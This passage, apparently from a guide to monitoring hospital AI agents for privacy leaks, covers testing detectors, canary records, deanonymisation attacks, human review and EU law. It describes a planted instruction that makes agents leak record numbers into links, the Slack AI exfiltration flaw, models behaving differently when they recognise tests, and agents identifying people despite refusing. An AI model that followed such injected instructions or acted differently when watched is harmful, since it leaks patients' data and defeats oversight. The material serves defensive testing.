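5. The answer is SHORTEN. The assistant changes its draft to "Tom Walsh can't meet on Tuesday", and the local monitor checks it again before sending it.
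6. The log records the time, message number, rule and verdict. The original draft goes into an encrypted store for 14 days in case someone disputes the decision.
7. Managers receive monthly totals by department, without any figure below 20 or any other figure that would reveal one by subtraction.

| Party | What it can read |
|---|---|
| Scheduling assistant | The data it has for its task, and its own drafts |
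| Local monitor | Every message between agents, in full |
| Outside model | Doubtful messages with identifiers masked, plus the role and task |
| Outside provider's staff | Normally nothing, but possibly a masked message that the provider's safety system flags |
| Hospital engineers | The log of verdicts, without message text |
| Privacy officer | A stored draft, after recording a reason for opening it |
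| Managers | Monthly totals |
| Tom's colleague | "Tom Walsh can't meet on Tuesday" |

If the agents exchange 10,000 messages a day with two identifiers in each, sending them all to an outside monitor would disclose 20,000 identifiers. If 2% of the messages are doubtful, this design would send 200 messages containing 400 identifiers. A filter with 96% recall would miss 16 of those identifiers, and one with 80% recall would miss 80. The provider would also receive any information about the patients' health in the doubtful messages. Someone who knew the billing office might recognise Tom from his treatment dates.

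The local monitor still reads everything, so its computer needs the strictest access controls in the system. Its only internet connection should be to the outside model, and engineers should need the privacy officer's approval to turn on full-text logging. They often turn it on to investigate a fault and then forget to turn it off.

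## Testing a monitor before relying on it

Detectors' scores vary so much between datasets that the hospital should run its own test before the monitor starts work and again whenever something changes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) cites a model trained on one collection of clinical notes that found only 39% of the names in another. Older tools that look names up in dictionaries found 97% of them.

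### Sampling and labelling the hospital's own text

The sample should be a random selection from every channel, department and language the monitor will read. It should include tool calls and memory writes, where detectors often do worse than in messages.

The hospital then splits the sample into a tuning half and a reporting half. Engineers read the errors in the tuning half and adjust the prompts and thresholds. They use the reporting half only to measure the result. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) reports an F1 of 98.87% for a program that replaces personal details with invented ones. But Jathanna chose some of the program's thresholds on the same data that produced this score, and acknowledges that the score may therefore be too optimistic.

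All of a patient's notes should go into the same half, because they share names and dates. Otherwise engineers could teach the monitor to recognise Tom Walsh's name in one note and then get credit for finding it in another. Burkin split the notes this way and wrote down the main comparisons before the final run, but had already measured one reporting half five times by then, and one of those measurements influenced a design choice. If engineers keep looking at a reporting half, it gradually becomes a second tuning half, so the hospital should set aside some text that nobody uses until the end.

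Two people should label each message separately, following a written rule about what counts, and a third should settle disagreements. If the monitor judges disclosures as well as identifiers, the labelers also need to record who may receive each detail. Human labels are often incomplete, so someone should review the monitor's apparent false alarms before counting them as errors.

### Planting invented records

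Labelled text shows what the monitor catches in a passage, but not where data goes in the running system. To find that out, the hospital can plant an invented patient whose details exist nowhere else. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, calls such details canaries. A test could work like this:

1. Engineers create a chart for "Orla Quennell", with an invented record number and diagnosis, that the scheduling agent may open only to find her appointment preferences.
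2. They put a harmless instruction in a document that every agent can read, telling agents to add the patient's record number to any link they produce.
3. They give the scheduling agent a routine request that is likely to retrieve both the chart and the document.
4. They search the replies, links, messages, tool calls, memory and logs for the record number and diagnosis.
5. They record where the details appeared, what the monitor did, and which versions of the model, prompt and permissions were running.

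The second step is based on a real weakness in Slack's AI. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that text in a public Slack channel could make the AI put a user's private information into a link. Slack fixed the problem and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Kota suggests a similar test for restrictions on data use. Engineers create matching records just before and just after an invented patient opts out of AI training, then check which of them reach the training set. An on-screen confirmation doesn't show whether the opt-out was applied to copies of the data further along.

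A search for exact values will miss paraphrases, as it did in AgentLeak, so a person or a language model also has to read the text. The invented patient should look ordinary, because some models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

Planted details can also cover what the labelled sample lacks, such as rare types of identifier. Burkin took discharge summaries from which the identifiers had already been removed and filled the blanks with invented ones, so every filled blank had a label without anyone reading the note. The method tests a monitor only in places where the original removal found something to remove.

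### Measuring recall by category and language

A monitor can have high overall recall and still miss most identifiers in one category. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas cancer notes, so a model could do well overall by finding dates. For unusual identifiers such as pager codes, Palacios and colleagues found that even the best models had a recall of only 50–78%.

The gap was even larger on Burkin's discharge summaries. An existing medical de-identifier found 99.3% of the identifiers whose type was clear from the surrounding words, such as a surname after "Dr.", but only 40.7% of the names without such a clue. Its overall recall of about 74% is therefore a poor estimate of its recall on either group.

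Results don't transfer reliably between languages or hospitals either. *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records* describes a detector that left 147 of 12,472 identifiers in the text. A second pass left only 41, which the paper attributes to spelling and grammar mistakes in the notes. In Texas, a second pass added nothing. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* uses English notes from one UK hospital group and draws no conclusions about other languages.

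### How many identifiers are enough

Suppose the monitor finds all 300 phone numbers in the reporting half. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true miss rate is m and the misses are independent, the chance of no misses among n identifiers is

(1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. A monitor that missed 1% or more of identifiers would catch all 300 less than 5% of the time, so if it catches them all, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When the monitor misses none, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 identifiers. One miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

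The hospital needs 300 identifiers for each category and language it wants to make a claim about. The Texas notes had about 55 identifiers each. If one in 100 were a pager number, finding 300 would take about 545 notes.

Identifiers from the same document count for less, because misses cluster. If all 300 were mentions of "Quennell" in one chart, they would be closer to one observation than to 300. A common correction for the effective sample size is

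n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of identifiers per patient and r is the correlation between misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for misses that always occur together. If the 300 identifiers come from 30 patients with ten each, and r is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent ones. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 5%, not 1%.

A test with no misses gives no information about r, so it is safer to count patients. If none of the 30 patients had a miss, the share of patients with at least one miss could still be nearly 10%. If there are misses, the hospital can estimate the uncertainty by redrawing whole patients from the sample many times and recalculating recall each time. Burkin did this 1,000 times. On the nursing notes, the version built for high recall found 2.8 percentage points more of the identifiers than the existing de-identifier did, with a 95% interval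 of 1.4 to 4.4.

The same calculation applies to attacks. Jathanna asked a language model to recover the original details from 100 queries where invented details had replaced them, and it recovered none. If each query counts as one trial, the true recovery rate could be as high as 3%. The same model recovered 1.53% of the details behind ordinary placeholders, so 100 queries are probably too few to show that invented replacements are safer.

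### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors give each message a score, and the hospital sets the threshold score that triggers an alert. Suppose the agents exchange 10,000 messages a day and 20 of them violate a rule. The hospital estimates that a missed violation costs €500 on average, and that dismissing a false alarm costs €5 in staff time. Tests on the tuning half give the recall and false-alarm rates for three thresholds.

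| Threshold | Recall | Harmless messages flagged | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Daily cost | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | €3,050 | 58% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 2 | 100 | €1,500 | 15% |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 0.4 | 998 | €5,190 | 2% |

The middle threshold costs the least. Switching to the low threshold would catch 1.6 more violations a day but add about 900 false alarms, or roughly 560 for each extra violation caught. At €5 per false alarm, the switch is worthwhile only if a missed violation costs more than about €2,800. The hospital may well decide that disclosing a diagnosis is that serious. The estimate is uncertain, but writing it down lets other people challenge it.

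When violations are rare, most alerts are false, as with scanning private messages for crimes. At the middle threshold, 85% of the monitor's alerts are false, though it flags only 1% of harmless messages. In a test set where half the messages were violations, 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. The hospital can therefore use planted violations to measure recall, but it has to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

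Burkin offers a real example of the same choice. The high-recall version missed 10 of 889 identifiers in the nursing notes, but only about 54% of what it flagged was an identifier. Another version missed 31, and 83.2% of what it flagged was an identifier. Whichever setting the hospital prefers, it should commit to a threshold before looking at the reporting half.

### Repeating the test after every change

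Small changes to a monitor can sharply lower its recall. When Burkin asked the language model to check its own findings and discard the false ones, precision rose by 3.3 percentage points but recall fell by 24.6. In Texas, a prompt that helped most models lowered one model's recall by 14 points.

Kota recommends repeating the planted-record test whenever the model, the search index, the way documents enter the system or the access rules change. New access rules can let an agent leak data, such as billing records, that it could not reach during the last test, even though they don't affect the monitor's ability to find a name. The hospital should also ask for a fixed version of any model that an outside company runs, because the company might otherwise update it without the hospital noticing.

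Engineers can automate the planted-record tests and run them after every change. Labelling a new sample takes more work but is still necessary from time to time, because staff adopt new abbreviations and the hospital opens new clinics. Testing doesn't catch every failure. Kota reports an October survey in which 42% of respondents who tested AI before release said that their testing had missed failures.

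### Trying to identify the patient

A monitor can mask every identifier on its list and still leave enough detail for someone to recognise a patient. A harder test than checking for those identifiers is to give the masked text to a language model and ask who wrote it or whom it describes. If naming the person is too difficult, the tester can ask the model to infer their age, home town or job.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the founding study, *Beyond Memorization*. They read 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes of each writer, including age, location and income. They then gave only the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time. One sample comment complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne, and GPT-4 inferred that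 the writer lived there.

The team then used a commercial masking tool from Microsoft to remove names, places, dates, numbers and other details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Masking helped most when a profile stated the attribute almost directly, cutting accuracy across attributes from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the hardest inferences, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers.

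#### Matching masked notes to patient records

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, tested masked notes from heart-failure patients in New York. They trained two small neural networks to produce lists of numbers, one from masked notes and the other from patients' administrative records. Training made the lists similar when the note and record belonged to the same person. Given a new note, the system picked the patient whose record matched best.

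With the best of three masking tools, the matcher identified about 40% of patients when 5% of the text was masked, and still identified 9% when more than 20% was masked. One patient was the only person in the database with a particular combination of age, gender and home city.

The 9% figure applies to notes the team chose because they contained many details from the patient's record. An early version that used the first note on file identified only 5% of patients. The attacker also needs the hospital's own records, which an outsider wouldn't normally have, but a hospital testing itself can run the attack on its own computers. Morris and colleagues suggest increasing the masking until the matcher identifies fewer than 1% of patients, although training the matcher takes tens of thousands of notes.

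#### Attackers that search the web

Newer attacks don't need a patient database. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave a web-searching agent summaries of posts by 338 Hacker News users, without names or links. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1–4. The team knew the answers because these users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The agent also named 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, though the team had to judge those matches by hand.

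*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sometimes identify people during ordinary tasks without being asked. A hospital should therefore also give its own agents masked text with a routine request and see whether they name the patient.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used a language model to write 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew the correct identity behind each one. The five best of 15 attackers each identified 47.0–48.3% of the people. Three models identified 15–28% without searching, using what they had learned in training. Everyone in the study had a public presence online, so the rates would presumably be lower for most patients.

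Some models refuse to name people, which can make masking look better than it is. When Wen and Li told the attackers to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, but its searches still found the right person in 62% of cases. A tester should count a refusal as no result and read the search log as well as the answer.

Running such an attack on real patients' notes would send details about the patients to a search company. The hospital could instead ask staff to volunteer their own text for the attack, and use the patients' notes only with a local matcher.

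### Having one model attack and another rewrite

An attack also reveals which words gave the person away, so the hospital can use it to repair the text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, turned this into a loop:

1. The attacking model reads the text, guesses the writer's attributes and explains each guess.
2. The rewriting model receives the guesses and removes the clues or makes them vaguer. For example, "waiting for a hook turn" might become "waiting to turn".
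3. The attacker reads the new version without seeing the old one and guesses again.
4. The loop stops when the attacker can't infer anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text and 66.3% after commercial masking. After three rounds of the loop it inferred 45.3%, and after five rounds 41.6%. Two rounds of rewriting with the attacker's guesses protected privacy more than five rounds without them. The loop hid precise details especially well. After three rounds GPT-4 inferred the writer's city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still inferred the country in 46.1%.

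Rewriting is riskier for medical notes than for Reddit comments, because a vaguer sentence may lose a fact that a doctor needs. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that plain masking may suit patient records better. A hospital could still use the attacker's explanations to show staff which passages to review.

The loop also needs a way to handle wrong guesses, because a confident but mistaken attacker causes unnecessary rewriting. *GuardianAgent* (2026) acts on a guess only if it appears in the original text or shares a word with it. This rule would also reject some correct guesses, such as "Melbourne" for the comment about the hook turn, which never mentions the city by name. A hospital knows the true answers, so it can compare the guesses with the patient's record instead.

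A monitor also needs a rule for text that never passes. *Guardian Agent Flow* (Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks what an agent is about to send to a website. It allows up to three rounds of rewriting, then tries to delete any private phrase that remains. The system blocks the message if a last check still finds a disclosure with confidence of 0.6 or more, or if the check itself fails.

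### Why passing one attacker is not enough

A text that passes the test has withstood only one attacker, with its particular knowledge and tools. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 was the attacker inside the best loop and also ran the test that produced the main results, so the loop had already revised its texts against the model that later tested them. Staab and colleagues state that their results don't guarantee anonymity against a more capable attacker.

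*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested this with 53 real interviews whose subjects an agent had already identified. The paper's own method, AURA, first has an agent search the web for details that could identify the person, such as an unusual project. It then runs an attack-and-rewrite loop to find the passages to change, and writes several replacements for them. The table shows how many people each attacker identified from the same protected text.

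| Protection | Least successful attacker | Most successful attacker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, fictional interviews | 5.6% (GPT-4.1 Mini, no search) | 85.3% (Kimi K3) | Wen and Li |
| Presidio, real interviews | 49.1% (GPT-5.1) | 75.5% (GPT-5.4-mini) | Li and colleagues |
| The 2024 loop, real interviews | 18.9% (Gemini-3-Flash) | 22.6% (GPT-5.4-mini) | Li and colleagues |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-27B, real interviews | 0% (Gemini-3-Flash) | 13.2% (GPT-5.4-mini) | Li and colleagues |

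The first row exaggerates the overall danger, because it comes from 143 interviews that at least one attacker had identified before masking. But it shows how much the choice of attacker matters. A hospital that tested Presidio with GPT-4.1 Mini and no web search would have concluded that it worked well.

In the last row, Gemini-3-Flash identified none of the 53 people, which supports an identification rate below about 5.5% with 95% confidence. GPT-5.4-mini then identified seven of them. The sample-size calculation accounts for chance in the choice of interviews, but its 5.5% limit applies only to attacks by Gemini-3-Flash.

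Stronger privacy protection also makes the text less useful. Li and colleagues found that Presidio kept 95.6% of the information a researcher would want, AURA's three main versions kept 72–76%, and the 2024 loop kept 66.3%.

Attackers improve quickly. On the fictional interviews masked by Presidio, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search, from April 2025, named 26.6% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 79.0%. This matters most for text that leaves the hospital, such as a set of notes for outside researchers, because the hospital can't recall it when a better attacker appears. The hospital should test this text with several of the strongest models available and release it only to people who have agreed not to identify patients. If the hospital deletes a masked message after 14 days and nobody has copied it, the message only has to withstand the attackers that exist during those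 14 days.

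## Dividing the work between people and machines

Testing shows the hospital roughly how often its monitor makes mistakes. Staff will still review some doubtful cases, so the hospital also needs to know how often they make mistakes, how long they take and what they see while checking.

### How many identifiers people miss

Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, had three clinicians separately mark the identifiers in 2,434 nursing notes from intensive care. A program then looked for anything they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled the disagreements. This process found 1,779 identifiers. A clinician working alone found 81% of them on average, with individual results from 63% to 94%.

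| Text | Who searched it | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nursing notes | One clinician | 81% | Neamatullah and colleagues |
| US nursing notes | Two clinicians combined | 94% | Neamatullah and colleagues |
| US nursing notes | Three clinicians combined | 98% | Neamatullah and colleagues |
| Other notes from the same database | Pattern-matching software from 2008 | 94% (estimate) | Neamatullah and colleagues |
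| UK radiology and pathology reports | One clinician, compared with another | 98.6% | *Benchmarking transformer-based models* |
| UK radiology and pathology reports | Best software tested | 95.0% | *Benchmarking transformer-based models* |

A second clinician caught about two thirds of the identifiers the first missed, reducing the miss rate from 19% to 6%, while precision fell by only one percentage point. A third clinician reduced the miss rate to 2%. If their misses had been independent, the rate would have been about 3.6% (0.19²) with two clinicians and 0.7% with three, so the clinicians tended to overlook the same identifiers.

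The two clinicians in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* did much better, probably because some of their reports followed templates. Each missed some of the words the other had marked, 1.4% for one and 3.3% for the other. These figures exclude words they both missed. Every difference came from one of them not noticing a word rather than from a disagreement about the rules, and they always agreed on whether the word counted once someone pointed it out.

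Even carefully checked labels have gaps. In Bordeaux, two experts labelled emergency notes and a third settled their disagreements. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, Russon and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models then found identifiers in 65 of the 2,066 notes that the experts had marked as free of them. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, a second reader found an average of 39 more identifying words per 500 notes, although the two readers agreed on more than 99.99% of all words. Agreement is nearly always high when most words are harmless, so it is a poor measure of how many identifiers were missed. Palacios and colleagues found similar gaps in the Texas labels.

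People are also slow. Clinicians read about 18,000 words, or 90 identifiers, an hour, according to Neamatullah and colleagues. If the hospital's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day of 100 words each, reading each day's messages once would take 56 hours, a day's work for seven full-time staff. The best language model tested in Texas took seconds per note and cost less than a cent. The case for using people first to find identifiers in bulk is therefore weak on both speed and accuracy. People are more useful for checking samples and supplying local knowledge, such as what "TCH" stands for.

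### How far people agree about privacy

People might have a stronger claim to judge what is private, since privacy rules exist to protect them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people and 13 language models to rate 250 texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). They took 25 texts from each of ten collections, including medical questions, company emails, anonymous confessions, tweets and restaurant reviews. The participants came from 45 countries and rated 20 texts each, so more than 50 people rated each text. Each model rated every text five times. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

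The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The people scored 0.39. The average across pairs of people was 0.54, but this figure is unreliable because each pair shared only 1.6 texts on average. The 13 models scored 0.58 with one another when their prompt described each point on the scale. The seven commercial models scored 0.84, while the two smallest models scored 0.13.

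The models' ratings agreed strongly with the average human rating of each text, and more closely than people's ratings agreed with one another. They agreed much less with any one person's ratings, about as well as two people's ratings agreed with each other.

This doesn't show that the models were better judges than people. An average of 50 ratings is easier to match than one person's ratings because it smooths out individual quirks. A typical participant would probably also match the average of everyone else better than they matched one stranger. A fair test would compare how well the models and individual people match the group average.

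The participants' comments help explain why they disagreed. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Others judged by the topic, or by how embarrassed the writer would be if identified. The models nearly always considered how sensitive the text was and how easily someone could identify the writer. Both criteria were in the models' instructions, which explains some of their consistency.

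The ratings also depended on which model was used. On average, models gave higher ratings than people did. For posts from a mental health forum, people averaged 3.2 and models averaged 3.8, with GPT-4o at 3.4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku at 4.5. A monitor that blocked everything rated 4 or above would probably block far more of these posts with Haiku than with GPT-4o, even with identical instructions.

A monitor that enforces one standard will treat similar messages alike, which makes its decisions easier to predict and audit. But if half the patients would rate a message 1 and the other half 5, a rating of 3 matches nobody's view. Tom Walsh may want nobody outside oncology to know about his chemotherapy, while another patient may have told everyone at work about theirs. A sensible arrangement is for the hospital to apply the legal minimum to everyone and let patients record stricter preferences,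 which the monitor enforces as rules so that it doesn't have to infer them from an average.

The survey respondents also judged how private a text was without being told who would receive it. Their answers therefore can't show whether Tom's oncologist or his colleague may read a message, which is usually what a monitor has to decide.

Model ratings cost much less than human ratings. Meisenbacher and colleagues paid £2,031 for 13,540 human ratings, or 15p each. The 16,250 model ratings cost less than $20, or about a tenth of a cent each.

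### When an AI judge agrees with a person

Agreement is easier when a violation is narrowly defined. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that search a user's private documents to answer other people's messages. It invented 48 users with nearly 32,000 documents and gave the users secrets to share only with certain confidants. Another model then talked to each assistant for up to ten rounds and tried to learn a secret.

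The assistants leaked secrets in 15.8% of conversations, and in 5.1% when instructed to protect them. But Kimi K2's leak rate under direct questioning rose from 14.6% to 18.1% with the instruction. The search software retrieved documents containing secrets in about 62% of turns with or without the instruction.

A panel of three smaller models decided by majority vote whether each conversation contained a leak, defined as the assistant revealing the secret's core details completely and explicitly. One person checked 100 conversations and agreed with the panel on 93. In the other seven, the panel reported a leak even though the assistant had only revealed part of the secret or given a strong hint, which did not meet the definition.

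At the leak rates above, a judge that never reported a leak would probably have agreed with the reviewer in 84–95 of 100 conversations, so the 93% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The seven disputed conversations are also the kind a hospital would care about. If the assistant tells Tom's colleague that he is "on the oncology ward every Tuesday", the hospital would want the monitor to flag it even though the assistant hasn't stated his diagnosis. The result supports using an AI judge to find blatant leaks, but provides much less evidence about hints.

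### When reviewers stop checking

Adding a person helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can make people follow a system's bad advice and overlook problems the system hasn't flagged. A privacy reviewer might therefore approve a wrong verdict or assume that an unflagged message is safe.

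In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested carbon emissions figures against tables in company reports. Some had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them accept more wrong suggestions. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked automation.

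A hospital can create the same problem by accident. If a reviewer can approve a disclosure with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the form encourages approval. Both choices should take about the same effort.

Trained staff may show less automation bias than participants in online experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, but their evidence of bias was much weaker. Online workers have little reason to care about the answer, whereas a privacy officer may have to explain a mistake to a patient.

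People can also become less careful when they review many requests, a problem often called alert fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

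Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer this result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and the danger was to software, not privacy. But the pattern is similar in ordinary use, where users approve 97% of these permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. People seem to look more closely when they get one substantial question instead of many small ones.

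The test also shows that an inattentive person adds little protection. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If testers had instead been able to release commands the classifier blocked, and had made the same choices, only 137 would have remained blocked. The order of the checks clearly matters, although a warning from the classifier would presumably have made the testers more careful.

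More generally, if a monitor lets through a share m of violations and a person then refuses a share r of those, the share that gets out is

m × (1 − r)

A reviewer who approves everything has an r of zero, so the same violations get through as before. The hospital has also paid for the review, delayed the message and shown it to one more person. Worse, managers may loosen the automatic checks because they believe a person is checking the messages.

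A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because most requests may be harmless. To estimate r, the hospital has to put invented violations into the queue and count how many the reviewer refuses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more work than people can properly check, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. Reviewers who have only confirmed a machine's verdicts for years may also lose the skill to judge cases themselves.

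### What reviewers see, and who answers for them

Having people review private data discloses it to them. In July 2019, The Guardian reported that contractors checking the quality of Apple's voice assistant, Siri, regularly heard confidential medical information, including discussions between doctors and patients. Siri had often started recording by accident. Apple suspended the programme within days, later apologised, and made human review of recordings opt-in.

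Both models and human reviewers can leak what they read, but a human reviewer may also know the patient. A hospital can limit what reviewers learn by showing them a masked message first and revealing the name only if they need it. It should also log who opened each message and avoid assigning a case to someone who works with the patient.

People have a clear advantage over machines because they can answer for a decision. Tom can ask the privacy officer why the hospital refused his request, and the officer can reconsider it or face discipline for ignoring it. A model can also give a reason, but the hospital can't hold it responsible. But naming a reviewer doesn't transfer the hospital's legal liability to that person, and it would be unfair to blame a reviewer who was given more cases than they could read.

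### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

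Article 22 almost certainly doesn't cover masking Tom's phone number or blocking a message that the assistant can rewrite. It might cover automatically refusing his erasure request, or blocking a referral if that delayed his treatment.

Adding a token human reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities say in guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a monitor's verdict could count as the decision if staff almost always follow it.

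Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They also need to remain aware of automation bias. Because the article requires oversight by "natural persons", a second AI can help a hospital's staff oversee the first but can't replace them.

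These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GDPR already applies in full.

A monitor that only masks identifiers is probably not high-risk. It could become high-risk if managers used its alerts to evaluate individual employees' behaviour, because the Act lists monitoring workers' performance and behaviour as a high-risk use. A system that handles emergency triage is high-risk with or without a monitor.

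### A worked division of labour

The monitor can act alone when the hospital can undo the action, or when there are too many cases for people to read. A person should decide when an error would be permanent or when the decision requires a legal judgement.

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release an unflagged message | Monitor | There are thousands a day |
| Mask an identifier in a copy | Monitor | The hospital still has the original |
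| Hold a flagged message and ask the agent to shorten it | Monitor | The agent can try again |
| Release a flagged message unchanged | Person | Nobody can take back a disclosure |
| Quarantine a suspect record | Monitor | Staff can restore it |
| Delete the only copy of a record | Person | Nobody can restore it |
| Refuse an erasure request | Person, with legal advice | It affects someone's rights |
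| Discipline an employee or report a breach | Person | It needs facts beyond the message |
| Change a rule or threshold | Person | It affects every later decision |

Messages about urgent care need an exception. If the monitor flags an emergency message to a treating doctor, the system should deliver it and ask for a review afterwards, because a delay could do more harm than the disclosure.

The hospital also needs a rule for an agent that keeps failing the check. It could refer a task to a person after three rejected drafts, much as Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Some disclosures should not be eligible for this referral. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, so users have to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

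In the earlier threshold example, 20 of the agents' 10,000 daily messages violate a rule. At the middle threshold, the monitor catches 18 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. In 90 of these 118 cases, the agent can finish its task without the flagged detail, and the other 28 wait for a person. These figures and those below are assumptions, which the hospital would replace with its own counts.

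| Cases for review | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages the agent can't shorten | 28 | 3 | 84 |
| Deletions of an only copy | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Erasure requests the hospital may refuse | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Sample of released messages | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Invented violations | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 68 | | 173 |

That is just under three hours of work. Two reviewers would get 34 cases each, fewer than the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers caught so little. They would read well under 1% of the messages. If the queue outgrows what they can handle, the system should keep holding the non-urgent cases and alert a manager, because releasing them automatically would remove the check when the agents were behaving most unusually.

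If four of the 28 waiting messages are real violations, the reviewers' main job is to release the other 24 so that work can continue. The monitor already misses two violations a day. A reviewer who approved all 28 messages would raise the number of violations that get out to six, so the hospital would have been safer leaving them all blocked.

The three invented violations a day show whether this is happening. Each reviewer would see about 30 over 20 working days. A reviewer who refused all of them could still be missing up to about 10% of violations, but one who approved half would stand out within weeks.

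With two violations among the nearly 9,900 messages released each day, a random daily sample of 30 would include one only about every 165 days. The hospital should therefore take most of the sample from messages that scored just below the threshold, and choose a few at random in case the scores are wrong.

The number of cases depends heavily on the threshold. At the low threshold, the monitor would raise about 1,018 alerts a day. If the agents could resolve the same share of those, around 240 would be left for a person, and handling just those would take 12 hours a day.

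## Supervising a system more capable than its monitor

A hospital has good reasons to use a capable model for its scheduling assistant and a much smaller one for the monitor. The monitor reads everything the agents send one another, so every message adds cost and delay. At the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Texas, just under one cent per note, checking 10,000 messages would cost nearly $100 a day, and waiting several seconds for each verdict would hold up the agents' work. A monitor that runs on the hospital's own computers also has to be small enough for them. The gap in capability may widen, because a vendor can upgrade the assistant overnight, while the hospital has to retest its monitor before changing it.

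A weaker monitor can still be useful, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A novice at the board game Go can't choose a master's moves but can count the score at the end. Scalable oversight methods try to exploit this difference. Researchers designed most of them for training, where the supervisor's verdicts become rewards that shape the stronger model. A privacy monitor judges messages from a finished system, so a hospital can use only parts of these methods.

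### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two equally capable models argue in front of a weaker judge:

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Once trained, the models can answer questions without debating.

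The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge doesn't need to follow every argument, because each model attacks the other's weakest point until they reach something the judge can check.

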